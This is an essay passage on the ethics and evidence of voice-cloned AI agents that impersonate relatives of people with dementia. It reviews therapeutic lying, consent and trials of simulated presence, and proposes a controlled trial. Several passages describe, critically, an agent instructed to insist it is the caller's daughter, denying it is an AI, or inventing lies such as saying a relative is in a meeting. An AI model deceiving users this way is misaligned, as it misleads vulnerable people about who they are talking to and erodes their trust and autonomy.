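Portacolone and colleagues found that people with cognitive disorders may make three mistakes about social robots, according to *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robots that coach older adults. They may misunderstand who or what is operating the device, think its feelings are genuine, or take it for another kind of thing, such as a real pet. A cloned relative can cause all of these mistakes. It can also mislead someone about *which* person is there. This kind of mistake hardly comes up with robot pets, because they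 aren't built to resemble a particular animal the person knew.

Kuo's story helps distinguish these beliefs, but it is weak evidence that such cases occur. It comes from a March 2026 opinion piece on KevinMD, a medical commentary website. Kuo reports hearing it from the son during a clinic visit, but doesn't give a date or name the product. Later, when imagining a better version of events, Kuo calls the mother "the grandmother". The case may be illustrative. Kuo never says that the woman has dementia, and most arguments for telling untruths in care depend on the person having dementia.

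### Who lies and who keeps quiet

Lying means saying something one believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Deception is broader and includes causing a false belief on purpose with a half-truth or a gesture. Casey, Lynch and colleagues, in *Telling ‘a good’ or ‘white lie’*, draw a similar line between explicit lies and implicit misleading. Someone who leaves a mistake uncorrected lets a false belief stand without having caused it.

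Kuo's account could fit any of these, depending on what the son did. If he told his mother that he would ring every morning and then installed the assistant, he lied. If he said nothing but gave the assistant his name and voice so that she would think it was him, he deceived her without lying. If he installed an ordinary assistant and she came to think it was him, he did neither at first. But he knew about her mistake by the time he spoke to Kuo and had apparently not corrected it.

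Meyers (2021) argues in *Deception and the Clinical Ethicist* that, on the face of it, lies of omission and lies of commission do not differ morally. On that view, a son who let his mother mistake the clone for him would not be excused by the fact that he never said anything false. Others think lying is morally different, because a person who asserts something invites the listener to rely on their word. This dispute matters little for cloned relatives, because the person who sets up the companion usually does far more than keep quiet. For example, a daughter who records her voice for an agent and saves its number under her own name has taken deliberate steps that lead her mother to a false belief.

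In *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology*, a study of professionals' views, one interviewee wondered whether it is deception if a person with dementia simply perceives a pet-shaped or baby-shaped robot as real. That is a fair question when staff have introduced the robot as a toy, but a daughter's voice is on a phone line because someone chose to put it there. Still, copying a voice is not deceptive in itself, since A.I.ways Call uses relatives' voices and tells people that they are talking to an AI.

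When an agent says "It's me, Mum", the people who set it up are responsible for that sentence if they could have foreseen it. A forger is responsible for the contents of a forged letter in much the same way, even though the letter has no intentions. It therefore makes little difference whether the agent itself can lie. Lying requires believing that a statement is false and wanting to mislead, and philosophers dispute whether a language model can believe or want anything.

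The company's customers know what they are buying, so the company does not deceive them. But it decides how the agent introduces itself by default and how it answers a recipient who asks whether it is real. A company that instructs its agent to insist that it is the recipient's daughter is planning to lie to every recipient, including people whose decision-making capacity nobody has assessed.

In most cases the person who arranges the clone is the main deceiver, and using it creates new occasions to lie outright. Suppose Anna has arranged a clone of her own voice for her mother, who tells her on Sunday how nice it was to talk that morning. Anna can lie and say "Yes, it was", or she can start explaining that her mother was talking to a clone. Her brother faces the same choice when he visits, although he may never have wanted the clone. Care staff face it too, and a care assistant who hands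 over the phone and says "It's your grandson" when the caller is a clone is lying on the family's behalf.

### Untruths that carers already tell

Carers lied to people with dementia long before anyone could clone a voice. In a 2006 survey of 112 care-home nursing staff by Ian James and colleagues in Newcastle, 98% admitted to lying to residents with dementia, and 85% wanted guidelines. The survey does not show how often lying helped. In *The use of the truth and deception in dementia care*, Turner and colleagues (2017) describe deception as "endemic" in long-term care. They interviewed general-hospital staff about how they choose between deceiving a patient and telling the truth.

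*The companion question*, a newsletter article from Age and AI, describes a typical case. A woman with advanced dementia asks for her daughter, who has died, and the family says the daughter is at work, to spare her renewed grief. The article raises the question of whether anything changes when a machine protects someone's inner world in this way. A cloned relative does change something, because it misleads the woman about who is talking to her, and if she rang for her daughter's company, she does not get it. The family's lie is about someone absent, and whoever tells it is in the room, can see how she takes it, and stays with her afterwards.

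After the Newcastle survey, James and colleagues drew up twelve guidelines for paid care workers, which FutureLearn's *Guidelines on therapeutic lying* reproduces. Under these guidelines, staff should lie only in the person's best interests, for example to ease distress, and only after assessing the person's capacity. They should obtain the family's consent. Once they have agreed on a lie, they should use it consistently and document it. They should write down when nobody should lie, and learn other strategies for those occasions.

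Documentation would be easy for a cloned-relative agent, because it can store a transcript of every call. Consistency is harder, because the real daughter may contradict what the agent said. The main difficulty is family consent, which in a care home lets people who know and love the resident act as a check on staff. If the daughter arranges the deception herself, she would also be the one consenting to it, so nobody else would check her decision. A nurse or a brother who gains nothing from the service could do so, but neither KindredMind's founder nor the product directories mention such a step.

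For *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?* (2011), Day, James and colleagues interviewed people with dementia individually, built a theory from their answers, and then interviewed them again to develop it. The participants accepted lies told in their best interest. Whether a lie was in their best interest depended partly on whether the person would be aware of it and on the carer's reason for telling it.

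Casey and colleagues held three focus groups with 14 people with memory problems, and three with 18 unpaid carers, in Ireland and Northern Ireland. Some of the people with memory problems at first rejected all lying, but then accepted a "small lie" to spare someone distress. They thought it was never acceptable if the person was likely to notice. Some worried about losing trust in their carers, and said the idea of being lied to made them feel more vulnerable. The carers disagreed with each other. One had no qualms about telling "a massive whopper" to keep the mood sweet, while another was unhappy about leading someone "further into the fog". The same project also surveyed 47 professionals and researchers, as summarised in the Institute of Public Health in Ireland's *Should I Lie*, and found no clear consensus in the literature.

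These studies are small, and most people who can take part in an interview or focus group are not the ones carers lie to most. But the condition about noticing is hard to meet with cloned relatives, because people who can still ring KindredMind's agent on their own are also the most likely to notice that their daughter's answers are odd, and those who would never notice often cannot make the call. The condition would allow the clone for a fairly narrow group who can call but would not notice, and for residents like Mme R., who have someone to hand them the phone.

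The carer's motive matters too. A therapeutic lie is meant to benefit the person cared for, whereas a clone benefits the carer as well. That need not make it wrong, since a nurse who calms a resident also makes her own shift easier. But Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, point out that some deception results from a lack of resources, which they find harder to defend. They also report that a therapeutic lie can lose its effect with use, so carers have to think of another. An agent that did this by itself would be inventing new lies for a particular person, and it is unclear who would have approved them.

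### The Mental Health Foundation's inquiry

The most thorough discussion of untruths in dementia care is *What is Truth?* (Kirtley and Williamson, 2022), which reports the findings of an inquiry by Britain's Mental Health Foundation. The inquiry's panel of 21 people, two of whom had dementia, met ten times between 2014 and 2016 and heard 18 expert witnesses. The report quotes a panel member as saying that 98% of professional carers use untruths "on a regular basis", but a survey of 112 staff could not establish that.

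The panel reserved "lie" for a blatant untruth that the carer initiates. It used "untruth" for anything short of the whole truth that a carer says to meet the person in her own reality. It ranked responses from least to most deceptive: telling the whole truth, looking for an alternative meaning, distracting, going along with the belief, and lying. Carers should start as close to the whole truth as they can and move away from it only if the truth causes unnecessary distress. They should lie only in extreme circumstances, to prevent physical or psychological harm.

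In one of the inquiry's examples, a care-home resident called Nora asks where her husband John is, but he is dead. A carer might take her to her room, look at photographs with her and talk about his funeral, then stay while she grieves. Or the carer might ask how she and John met, to find out whether she is missing him in particular or just wants a hug. A carer who knows Nora loves gardens might offer to show her the new tulips.

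KindredMind's agent does something similar when Thomas's mother asks for her own mother and the agent asks for a fond memory. On the panel's scale, those words are close to the truthful end. The voice is at the other end, because the daughter has arranged in advance for her mother to mistake the agent for her. People with dementia do not start out believing that a computer is their daughter. The agent has to give them that belief, so the defence that carers merely go along with a belief the person already has does not cover the voice.

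The panel also advised against what it called environmental lies, meaning artificial surroundings designed to deceive, such as a bus stop where no bus will come or a painted shop front that sells nothing. It preferred a small real shop inside the home. A cloned daughter on the phone resembles the bus stop because its design leads people to expect something that will not arrive. However, some of the panel's objections apply less to a clone. The panel feared that a mock 1950s pub would mean nothing to a resident who never went to pubs, whereas a family can tailor an agent to one person. The agent also answers questions and can raise an alarm, so it provides a real service, though under a false identity.

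Other findings from the inquiry suggest that some people should never have a clone of a relative. According to the report, dementia can make people believe that a relative is an impostor. Kirtley and Williamson add that people with paranoid beliefs often look for evidence that others are lying to them. If a mother who suspects that her daughter has been replaced gets a call from an artificial daughter, her suspicion is correct, and her family can no longer honestly reassure her.

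### How far care robots may deceive

In *Robot lies in health care*, Matthias (2015) proposed four criteria for when a robot may deceive a patient. As Cox and colleagues summarise them, the deception must be in the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, avoid harm, and be transparent.

A clone that calms a frightened woman may well be in her best interests, and it could even increase her autonomy if her family would otherwise take her phone away. But it also reduces her control, because she can no longer tell when she has reached her daughter. Whether it harms her depends partly on whether promises to her are broken and whether her complaints of pain go unread. The deception can be called transparent if she could find out the truth by asking, which rules out a clone that denies being an AI.

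There is some direct evidence of how people feel about a robot with a relative's voice. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 older people, 17 family carers and 23 professional carers in Switzerland. The older participants were 87 on average. All of them watched a video of Pepper, a roughly human-shaped robot, and the idea of giving it a loved one's voice prompted talk of deception. One older participant did not want this and said, "If it's the son, then it's the son, then I can react to that." One man did not want his father to feel that Pepper was his son.

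One professional carer, whose own mother had dementia, took the opposite view. Her mother's carers once rang her at work while her mother raged in the background, and neither she nor anyone else in the family could go. She said she would have been glad to send a Pepper robot with her voice at such a moment.

None of them was judging a voice on the phone, though. Wangmo and colleagues think voice assistants without a body may deceive people more easily than the robot Pepper would, but the interviewees did not associate deception with such devices.

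Companion robots in general worry people less. In *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, a survey of 67 younger adults, only 20 raised any ethical concern. Cox and colleagues describe research in nursing homes where people were apprehensive about robot pets, but most became comfortable with them after seeing them in use. They may have found that their fears were exaggerated, but they may also have stopped thinking about the deception when they saw the residents' pleasure, which would not make the deception acceptable.

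### Telling someone who will forget

*Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of the ethical literature, reports that some authors think patients have a right to know who or what they are interacting with, and that others think misleading people with dementia about this is particularly wrong. But suppose Anna's mother rings ten times a day and forgets each answer within minutes. It isn't obvious what telling her that she is talking to an AI would achieve, or how it would affect her. None of the studies above tested this, so we have to reason from what is known about memory.

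*Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias*, a review for caregivers, reports that people with Alzheimer's can forget a film clip but keep the emotion it caused. So an upsetting disclosure can keep hurting someone who has forgotten what it was about, and a comforting call could likewise keep comforting them. Families also can't count on the person forgetting. *Emotional Memory in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease* (Okada and Matsuo, 2012) describes two patients who lost a close relative and remembered the death for a long time, even as their disease progressed. Two cases show only that this can happen, but a mother who discovers that her daughter's voice was a machine might remember that too.

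Anna could explain the service once, on a good morning, play her mother a sample, and ask whether she would like it. Her mother may well understand a minute later, but by the afternoon she has forgotten, and when she rings she believes she is talking to Anna, just as she would if Anna had said nothing. The explanation risks little distress, and Anna is there to comfort her if it upsets her. The conversation is useful mainly for finding out what her mother thinks. If Anna tries it on four good mornings and her mother reacts the same way each time, that is decent evidence of a settled attitude, even if her mother remembers none of the conversations.

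A notice on every call tells Anna's mother that she is talking to a computer when she needs to know it. She may understand this for a few sentences, but she then forgets the notice while Anna's voice goes on, and a minute later she is probably unsure or believes it is Anna again. Playing the notice in a different voice might make it clearer. The notice is less distressing than telling a widow every day that her husband has died, because the news is only that Anna is busy. But her mother rang because she was frightened, and about 300 times a month she would hear that her daughter had not answered. If a little of that disappointment stays with her each time, she could be miserable by evening without knowing why.

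The agent could instead tell the truth only when she asks. If she never asks, she believes throughout that she is talking to Anna, and is spared any distress from being told otherwise. If she does ask, she learns the truth when she already suspects something, and it may frighten her or make her feel foolish. A false answer would still be worse, because the agent would be talking her out of something real she has noticed about her situation. By the standard of Casey's participants, her question is a reason to stop, because it shows that she can notice the deception. But people rarely ask directly. She may mean the same question when she says "You sound funny today", and the agent could easily think she is asking whether Anna has a cold.

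A short phrase such as "This is Anna's helper, in Anna's voice" would avoid the word "computer". A minute later, Anna's mother might believe that someone is helping Anna, which is nearly right, though she may picture a human assistant. Or she may have caught only the name and the voice, and believe it is Anna. The phrase probably upsets her less than a formal notice would, because it first tells her who is looking after her. It also corrects the belief that Anna is on the line, at least for as long as she remembers it. It leaves unclear what kind of thing the helper is, and the agent should tell her plainly if she asks.

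The best arrangement probably combines the conversation on good mornings, the short phrase on every call, and a truthful answer to any sign of doubt. The family would have to watch her mood and adjust. Kirtley and Williamson note that a person's sense of reality can fluctuate, so a response that helps at one moment may upset her at the next. They also advise carers to try the whole truth again later, even if it caused distress before. What the agent says about Anna also has to be true. If KindredMind's openly artificial assistant says that Kirstin is in a meeting when she isn't, it has lied to her mother, even though it isn't pretending to be anyone.

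None of this is necessary for a recipient who can remember what she hears. If the woman in Kuo's article was lonely but had no dementia, her son could have told her what the assistant was and let her decide whether she still wanted to talk to it. The guidelines and studies of therapeutic lies would not excuse him, because they are based on the assumption that the truth would cause pointless distress to someone who cannot work through it.

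Abdool sets a stricter test in a University of Waterloo thesis on deception in care. Under this test, deception is justified only if, among other conditions, the patient has a significant chance of recovery and is told the truth later. A family could meet these two conditions for a patient who is delirious after an operation by telling her about the clone once she recovers. The test rules out using the clone to deceive someone with progressive dementia, because she will not recover.

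### Agreeing in advance

If Anna's mother agreed to the deception while she still had capacity, Anna might not seem to wrong her. We don't usually think a doctor wrongs a patient who has asked not to hear the prognosis, and a mother could likewise say, "When I'm frightened and you can't come, let me think it's you." Her daughter would then be carrying out her wishes, which would answer one of the Sparrows' charges, that the daughter manages her mother like an object.

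Families cannot assume that most people would agree to be deceived in this way. In *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed 825 responses to their June 2020 online survey of American adults. They asked how comfortable people would be if they had dementia and their main support person let them believe that an artificial companion was a real human. About 44% would be very uncomfortable and another 26% somewhat uncomfortable. The combined share was 73% among those aged 65 and over and 64% among younger people. Participants who reported memory problems, about a quarter of the sample, answered much like the rest.

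The sample was almost entirely white and more educated than average. Berridge and colleagues also asked about a slightly different situation, in which someone is allowed to go on believing that a companion is human, rather than led to believe that it is a particular relative. Some people might mind less if the voice belonged to a daughter they love, but I expect others would mind more for the same reason.

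In the comments, many participants said they could not tell how they would feel with dementia, or that it would depend on how far the illness had progressed. Another 16 predicted that they would not care. Someone who signs an advance agreement is guessing how she will feel in a state of mind she has never experienced. Kirtley and Williamson report that the inquiry heard many examples of people whose opinions changed substantially in later years.

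A person's earlier and present wishes may conflict. Suppose Anna's mother once said that no machine should ever pretend to be her daughter, but now she is often terrified, and Anna's cloned voice calms her. The case for obeying the earlier wish is that she understood the question then and doesn't now, and that she was deciding how she wanted to live her whole life, including its end. The case for the present wish is that she is afraid now, and had never felt that fear when she refused. If an openly artificial voice or a human stranger can calm her reasonably well, Anna should respect the refusal, because doing so does her mother little harm. If everything else has failed, the refusal becomes much harder to defend, and reasonable people will disagree about it.

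The opposite conflict is easier to resolve. If Anna's mother agreed to the voice years ago but now hangs up on it or asks who it is, Anna should stop using it. The agreement allowed Anna to use the voice but didn't oblige her mother to put up with the calls, and Anna doesn't wrong her mother by choosing not to deceive her.

Even a valid agreement covers only what the mother had in mind. She may have agreed to be led to believe that her daughter is on the line, but not to false promises of a visit or to relatives reading what she says. She might also agree mainly because she doesn't want to be a burden, especially if the daughter who asks her is worn out. Kirtley and Williamson suggest asking people in advance how flexible they want their carers to be about the truth, which is more useful than a yes or no. Anna's mother could say that the agent may answer at night but must never promise a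 visit, and that it must tell her the truth if she asks. She could also name somebody other than Anna to decide when it should stop.

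## Whether a relative's voice calms or comforts

Most of the evidence that a relative's cloned voice might calm someone comes from recordings, which researchers have played to agitated people in care homes and hospitals since the 1990s. Researchers have tested agents that converse in a cloned voice only in small pilots, none of which appears to have had a control group.

### Recordings in care homes

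In *Simulated presence therapy for dementia*, Abraha, Rimland and colleagues (2020) reviewed the trials for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They looked for studies that assigned people, at random or nearly so, to a relative's recording or to either another treatment or ordinary care. By April 2020 only three trials qualified, with 144 care-home residents in total. Most were women with severe dementia, and the mean age was over 80. Abraha and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, the lowest of four grades, and drew no conclusion about whether the therapy works.

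The results of the three trials depended heavily on who measured them and what the recording was compared with.

In 1997 Cohen-Mansfield and Werner worked with residents who shouted, complained or repeated themselves several times a day. Each resident spent two weeks with a video made by a relative, two with favourite music, two with visits from a trained research assistant, and two with nothing extra. In tape recordings made near the residents, disruptive speech fell by 46% during the family video, 31% during music, 56% in the research assistant's company and 16% with nothing extra. Company from a stranger therefore worked at least as well as a video of a relative. Constant requests for attention fell by 94% when the research assistant was there. Of the behaviours in the trial, these requests are probably the most similar to a mother repeatedly phoning her daughter.

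However, nurses who rated the same residents at the end of each fortnight noticed no effect from any of the treatments. The analysis also covered only 32 of the 60 enrolled residents. Eleven of the other 28 dropped out of it because they had become quiet without any help.

Camberg and colleagues (1999) came closer to testing the voice. They compared a tape of someone reading emotionally neutral newspaper articles with a relative's tape, which used the same one-sided telephone format as Woods and Ashley's. The 54 residents heard each tape over 17 days. Nurses logged that the relative's tape reduced agitation more often than the newspaper tape or ordinary care did. Trained observers, who did not know which treatment a resident was getting, found no difference in agitation.

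Either group could have been wrong. The nurses knew they were playing a tape, and may have guessed which one and hoped it would work. The observers came at fixed times, and the relative's tape was playing in only about 12% of their observations, so they could easily have missed a brief effect. The nurses also tended to play the tapes when they had a free moment, rather than when a resident was upset. The observers did find that residents looked happy more often during the relative's tape (11% of the time) than during the newspaper articles (2.2%), but the relative's tape did not clearly beat ordinary care on the same measure.

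Garland, Beer and colleagues (2007), in *A Comparison of Two Treatments of Agitated Behavior in Nursing Home Residents*, played 15-minute tapes to 30 Australian residents with very severe dementia. Each resident heard a relative recalling good times, music the resident used to like, and a psychologist reading from a gardening book in a neutral tone. Observers counted agitated behaviour every two minutes before, during and after the tape.

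While the tapes were playing, the relative's recording reduced physical agitation, such as pacing, more than the gardening book did, and about as much as music. Both the relative's recording and the gardening book reduced verbal agitation compared with ordinary care, with no clear difference between the two. Fifteen minutes after the tapes ended, residents who had heard their relative were no calmer on either measure than with ordinary care.

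The effect varied widely between residents. Garland and colleagues report that agitated behaviour fell by half or more in many cases, but other residents became more agitated, and a few threw the headphones away. They did not publish the standard deviations that Abraha and colleagues needed to calculate an average effect size. They also found that families often struggled to remember enough happy events to fill a tape. An agent would have the same problem, because its memories also have to come from the family.

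A 2008 review by Zetteler was more encouraging. It pooled four studies and found an average improvement of 0.70 standard deviations (95% interval 0.38 to 1.02), which researchers would normally call a medium to large effect. But only one of the four, Garland's trial, met Cochrane's standard. The original study by Woods and Ashley compared 27 residents before and after treatment with no proper control, and another study had six participants, who apparently had some choice over which treatment they got. Zetteler did not assess the risk of bias in any of the four.

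In all three trials, the voice and the words changed together. Garland's residents heard either a daughter talking about a family holiday or a stranger reading about plants. If the daughter's recording worked better, the reason may have been her voice, the holiday story, or the warmth with which she spoke. To find out, a trial would have to play residents a stranger telling the family's stories or the daughter reading the gardening book, and none of these trials did.

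Recent work on recordings has not filled the gap. Shah, Basapur and colleagues (2025), in *Does an Audio Wearable Lead to Agitation Reduction in Dementia*, tested Memesto, a phone in a case worn round the neck that plays music and recorded messages. They aimed to recruit 20 people with dementia but recruited nine. After ten weeks, six of the nine had improved by at least 30% on an agitation score that multiplies the behaviour's frequency by its severity. Relatives' average rating fell from 6.1 to 2.7 out of 12, whereas professional carers' fell only from 5.3 to 4.1. With nine people that difference could be chance, but relatives who have chosen the messages and hope they work may also rate generously.

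Shah and colleagues had no control group and recruited participants because they were agitated. People whose symptoms are bad when a study begins tend to be somewhat better ten weeks later regardless of treatment, an effect called regression to the mean. The device also combined music with messages, so even a real improvement would be weak evidence about the effect of voices. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the device. The team calls for a larger study with a sham device.

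On the software-review site G2, KindredMind describes its product as built on simulated presence therapy and "validated in a 2024 randomized controlled trial". It does not name the trial there, or say how many people took part or what treatment was tested. The wording suggests a trial of recordings, not of KindredMind's own agent. Cochrane's search ended in 2020, so a good trial from 2024 could change what the evidence shows, but a claim that nobody can trace to a publication is no reason to buy the service.

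ARIIA, an Australian aged-care research body, advises care homes to use recordings cautiously until more is known about possible harms, perhaps with a trained practitioner in charge. It thinks recordings could be cheaper and safer than drugs and pleasant for many residents.

### Confused patients in hospital

Better evidence that a familiar person can calm someone, at least briefly, comes from patients with delirium, a sudden state of confusion that often accompanies serious illness. *Using Simulated Family Presence to Decrease Agitation in Older Hospitalized Delirious Patients* (Waszynski, Milner and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that enrolled 126 agitated patients at a Connecticut hospital, 111 of whom completed it. About 60% of them also had dementia. When a patient became agitated and no family was there, Waszynski played a one-minute greeting that a relative had filmed, a one-minute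 video of rain falling on tropical plants, or nothing.

An expert then watched short films of the patients, in random order and without sound, and scored their agitation on a scale from 14 (none) to 56. During the family video, 94% of patients became less agitated than before, compared with 70% during the nature video and 30% with usual care. In the minute after the family video ended, 60% were still calmer than at the start, compared with 35% with usual care. After half an hour, the groups no longer differed reliably.

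The median scores, meaning the score of the middle patient in each group, make the effect look smaller:

| | Before | During | Just after | 30 minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family video | 16 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Nature video | 17 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Usual care | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |

These patients were only mildly agitated at the start, partly because the worst moments had often passed by the time Waszynski reached the bedside with a camera. The median score fell two points during both the family video and the rain. The family group's median reached 14, the lowest possible score, so some of the family video's advantage may not have shown up on the scale. By the half-hour mark, the usual-care group had settled to the same level without any video.

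The trial has a weakness that could bias its results in the other direction. The expert also received a transcript of what each patient said, since the scale covers speech. A patient who greeted a daughter by name would have shown the expert which video was playing.

The family video clearly had an effect while it was on. But unlike the rain, it had a face, a voice, a greeting and the patient's name, and any of these might have held a confused person's attention. Waszynski and colleagues also point out that a video cannot help someone who is agitated because they are in pain or need the toilet.

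An effect that ends when the voice stops is still useful. A nurse may need five quiet minutes to change a dressing, and an agent, unlike a one-minute film, can keep talking for as long as that takes. Such a brief effect helps much less with repeated phone calls. KindredMind tells customers on G2 that "the anxiety resolves" when the parent hears the voice, and that the caregiver sleeps through the night, but nothing in Garland's or Waszynski's results suggests that the calm outlasts the call by hours. In *Supportive Interventions Involving Family Carers of Patients With Delirium Superimposed on Dementia*, Ashton‐Gough, Lynch and Goodman (2025) reviewed 15 papers on involving families in hospital care and found a similar gap. Researchers had often measured staff workload or the family's satisfaction, but had shown lasting benefits to patients less clearly.

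The largest trial of family voices took place in intensive care and aimed to prevent confusion, not to soothe people who were already upset. *Delirium Reduction via Scripted Family Voice Recordings in Critically Ill Patients* (Munro et al., 2025) reports on 178 adults on ventilators in two Florida hospitals. For half of them, a bedside speaker played a two-minute message from a relative every hour during the day, for up to five days. The relatives read from a script that told the patient where they were, the time of day and who was looking after them. The other patients had a silent speaker.

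Munro and colleagues conclude that the messages prevented delirium. Mark Giza, who reviewed the trial for The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive-care research, was less sure. Patients who heard the messages were free of delirium on 34.8% of days, and the others on 33.7%, a difference of less than two hours a week. Before adjustment, the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). It became highly significant only after Munro and colleagues adjusted for other factors, including the number of recordings each patient had heard, which is hard to interpret when half the patients heard none.

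In the trial, patients who heard more messages also had more days without delirium. Length of stay may explain some of this, because patients who spend longer in intensive care hear more messages and have more days to count. Giza thinks the statistical model was appropriate but wants more data before hospitals adopt the recordings widely. He also notes that nobody can tell whether the familiar voice or the content of the messages made the difference. The trial excluded people with dementia, so it has little bearing on KindredMind's customers even if the effect is real.

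### Live calls in a cloned voice

An agent could be more calming than a recording because it can reply, but it could also be less calming, since a badly timed pause or an odd answer might spoil the impression of a familiar person. Evidence about recordings cannot show which is true.

The Korean pilot of A.I.ways Call, which reported the 70% drop in expressions of anxiety among people with early dementia, also found more remarks about the relationship, such as "I feel reassured because you're here". According to Branding in Asia, relatives felt less burdened by repeated calls. The app had told the people with dementia that they were speaking to an AI. They may have forgotten this, or they may have been polite to something they knew was a machine. People commonly sound less anxious at the end of a friendly chat than at the start, whoever the chat is with. The pilot had no comparison group,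 so the 70% drop could come from the relative's voice, from having company, or simply from a bad moment passing.

In a pilot by Noufi and Ravi, participants aged 65 or over who lived in the community each chose a relative or friend, whose voice the researchers then cloned. An AI agent used that voice to call them once a week for eight weeks and ask how they were. Of the 49 people who enrolled, 36 began the calls. The main obstacle was finding and signing up the voice donors, which may be why many of the others never started.

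All 36 people who began the calls stayed to the end, completing 284 of the 288 calls (98.6%). Noufi and Ravi had set seven targets beforehand for deciding whether a larger study was worth attempting. The pilot fully met five and partly met the other two. There was no recorded harm to any participant.

This is good evidence that older people will take such calls, at least when a study pays them. After the payments stopped, participants could still call the agent themselves. Over the next three weeks, eight of them made ten calls in total. At the earlier rate of one call a week, 36 people would have had 108. Making a call takes more effort than answering one, so the comparison is a little unfair, but few participants seem to have missed the agent badly.

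The pilot gives much weaker evidence on whether the calls made people feel better. Participants reported somewhat less isolation and loneliness, but neither change was statistically significant. The odds ratio for the isolation question was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 1.07).

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Suppose, for example, that half of the participants felt isolated before the calls, so the odds of feeling isolated were one to one. An odds ratio of 0.35 would reduce them to 0.35 to one, so about 26% of participants would feel isolated afterwards, which would be an excellent result for a weekly phone call.

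The interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. In the invented example, an odds ratio of 0.11 would mean that the share of people who felt isolated fell from 50% to 10%, and 1.07 would mean that it rose to 52%. The data fit both values and everything in between. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and because the interval includes 1, the result is not statistically significant. Thirty-six people were too few to tell a large improvement from none, so the result does not show that the calls had no effect.

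The pilot's deeper problem was that it had no control group, which a narrower interval would not have solved. Even if thousands of people had taken part and their isolation had clearly fallen, they might have joined at a low point and recovered by themselves, as in the Memesto study. The weather might have improved over the eight weeks, or people might have given kinder answers to researchers they had come to like. Asking a brother to donate his voice could have prompted him to ring more often. A weekly call could also help regardless of whose voice it uses. A control group goes through the same eight weeks with the same surveys, so researchers can subtract whatever would have happened anyway. Noufi and Ravi say they cannot attribute any change to the calls.

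Participants' experience also varied with whose voice they heard, and those who heard a brother, sister or adult child were the most positive. This result is fragile, which makes it a weak basis for advice about whose voice to clone. Only four people heard a sibling, so one participant in a bad mood could have changed the ranking. A test of whether the groups differed at all gave a P value of 0.04, which means that differences at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if the relationship made no difference.

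That would normally count as significant, but Noufi and Ravi ran many tests, and enough tests will produce a few such results by chance. After they corrected for this, the false discovery rate was 0.27, which means that about 27% of results at least this strong would be expected to be false positives. Participants also chose their own donors, and someone with a brother willing to record his voice may have a happier family to begin with. Noufi and Ravi therefore offer the pattern only as a hypothesis for a larger trial.

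The pilot's abstract doesn't mention dementia, so the pilot can't be used as evidence that a clone calms people with dementia. The abstract also doesn't mention the authors' employers, so a reader should check whether either author has a stake in such a service before relying on the pilot. Some participants disliked something about the identity of the voice, which matters more for attachment than for calm.

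### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have compared the same agent speaking in a relative's voice and in a pleasant unfamiliar one. Cloning makes that comparison practical because a speech model can produce the same sentence in either voice. Garland could not have asked a stranger to tell a family's stories exactly as the daughter told them.

Noufi and Ravi recommend separating how a voice sounds from the way its owner talks. For someone with dementia, it would be at least as useful to separate the sound from the claim to be the relative. Using the daughter Anna again, a trial could compare three kinds of call:

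- The agent speaks in Anna's voice and says it is Anna.
- The agent speaks in Anna's voice and says it is Anna's helper.
- The agent speaks in an unfamiliar voice and says it is Anna's helper.

The language model, the family's facts and the rules would be the same in all three. If Anna's mother is calmer when a helper has Anna's voice than when it has a stranger's, the sound of the voice matters. If she is calmer still when the agent claims to be Anna, the deception also helps calm her, and her family would at least know how much benefit it brings. An ethics committee might not allow calls in which the agent claims to be Anna, but the most important comparison, between the two kinds of helper, would still be possible.

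The unfamiliar voice has to be as good as the relative's cloned voice. If researchers used a stock satnav voice, the clone might do better only because people dislike the stock voice. For each recipient's unfamiliar voice, they could instead use the clone of another participant's relative, with that relative's permission, matched for sex, age and accent. Every voice would then be familiar to one recipient and unfamiliar to another, so differences in warmth or sound quality would cancel out across the trial.

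Because people respond so differently, each recipient should serve as their own control, trying every kind of call in random order for two weeks each, with a week's break in between. Cohen-Mansfield and Werner used the same timing. Changing the voice with every call would produce results faster, but it could frighten someone who hears her daughter's voice on one call and a stranger's on the next.

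The right measure depends on what the companies promise. If they promise that a call settles the fear that would prompt the next one, the trial should record how long it takes before the recipient rings again in distress, which the phone line can log automatically. A long gap might only mean that she has mislaid the phone, so someone should also rate her mood during the call and then 15 minutes, half an hour and two hours later. As in Waszynski's trial, the raters should not know which voice she has heard, which means removing names from any transcripts they read.

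The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. For a trial in which everyone tries both voices, a standard approximation is

n ≈ 7.85 / d²

where n is the number of people who finish, and d is the average difference between the voices divided by the standard deviation of that difference from person to person. The constant gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. For a modest difference of 0.3, about 90 people would have to finish. Noufi and Ravi's 36 would be enough only for a difference of nearly 0.5, and Garland's 30 for slightly more than that. Cohen-Mansfield and Werner lost almost half of their participants, so a cautious researcher would enrol about 170 to be left with 90.

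The trial also needs a rule for interpreting a small difference. Because an unfamiliar voice avoids copying anyone, families only need to know whether it is nearly as good as the clone. Researchers should decide in advance how much extra calm would justify using a clone, ideally after asking people with early dementia and their carers. If the whole confidence interval for the clone's advantage falls below that amount, the unfamiliar voice is good enough. If the interval is as wide as Noufi and Ravi's, the trial was too small, and neither a company nor a critic should be able to present it as showing whether the clone works.

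Some recipients will probably get worse, as a few of Garland's residents did. Someone other than the voice donor should be able to withdraw them from the trial immediately. The published results should include how many got worse, because the average can look good even if a few people were terrified.

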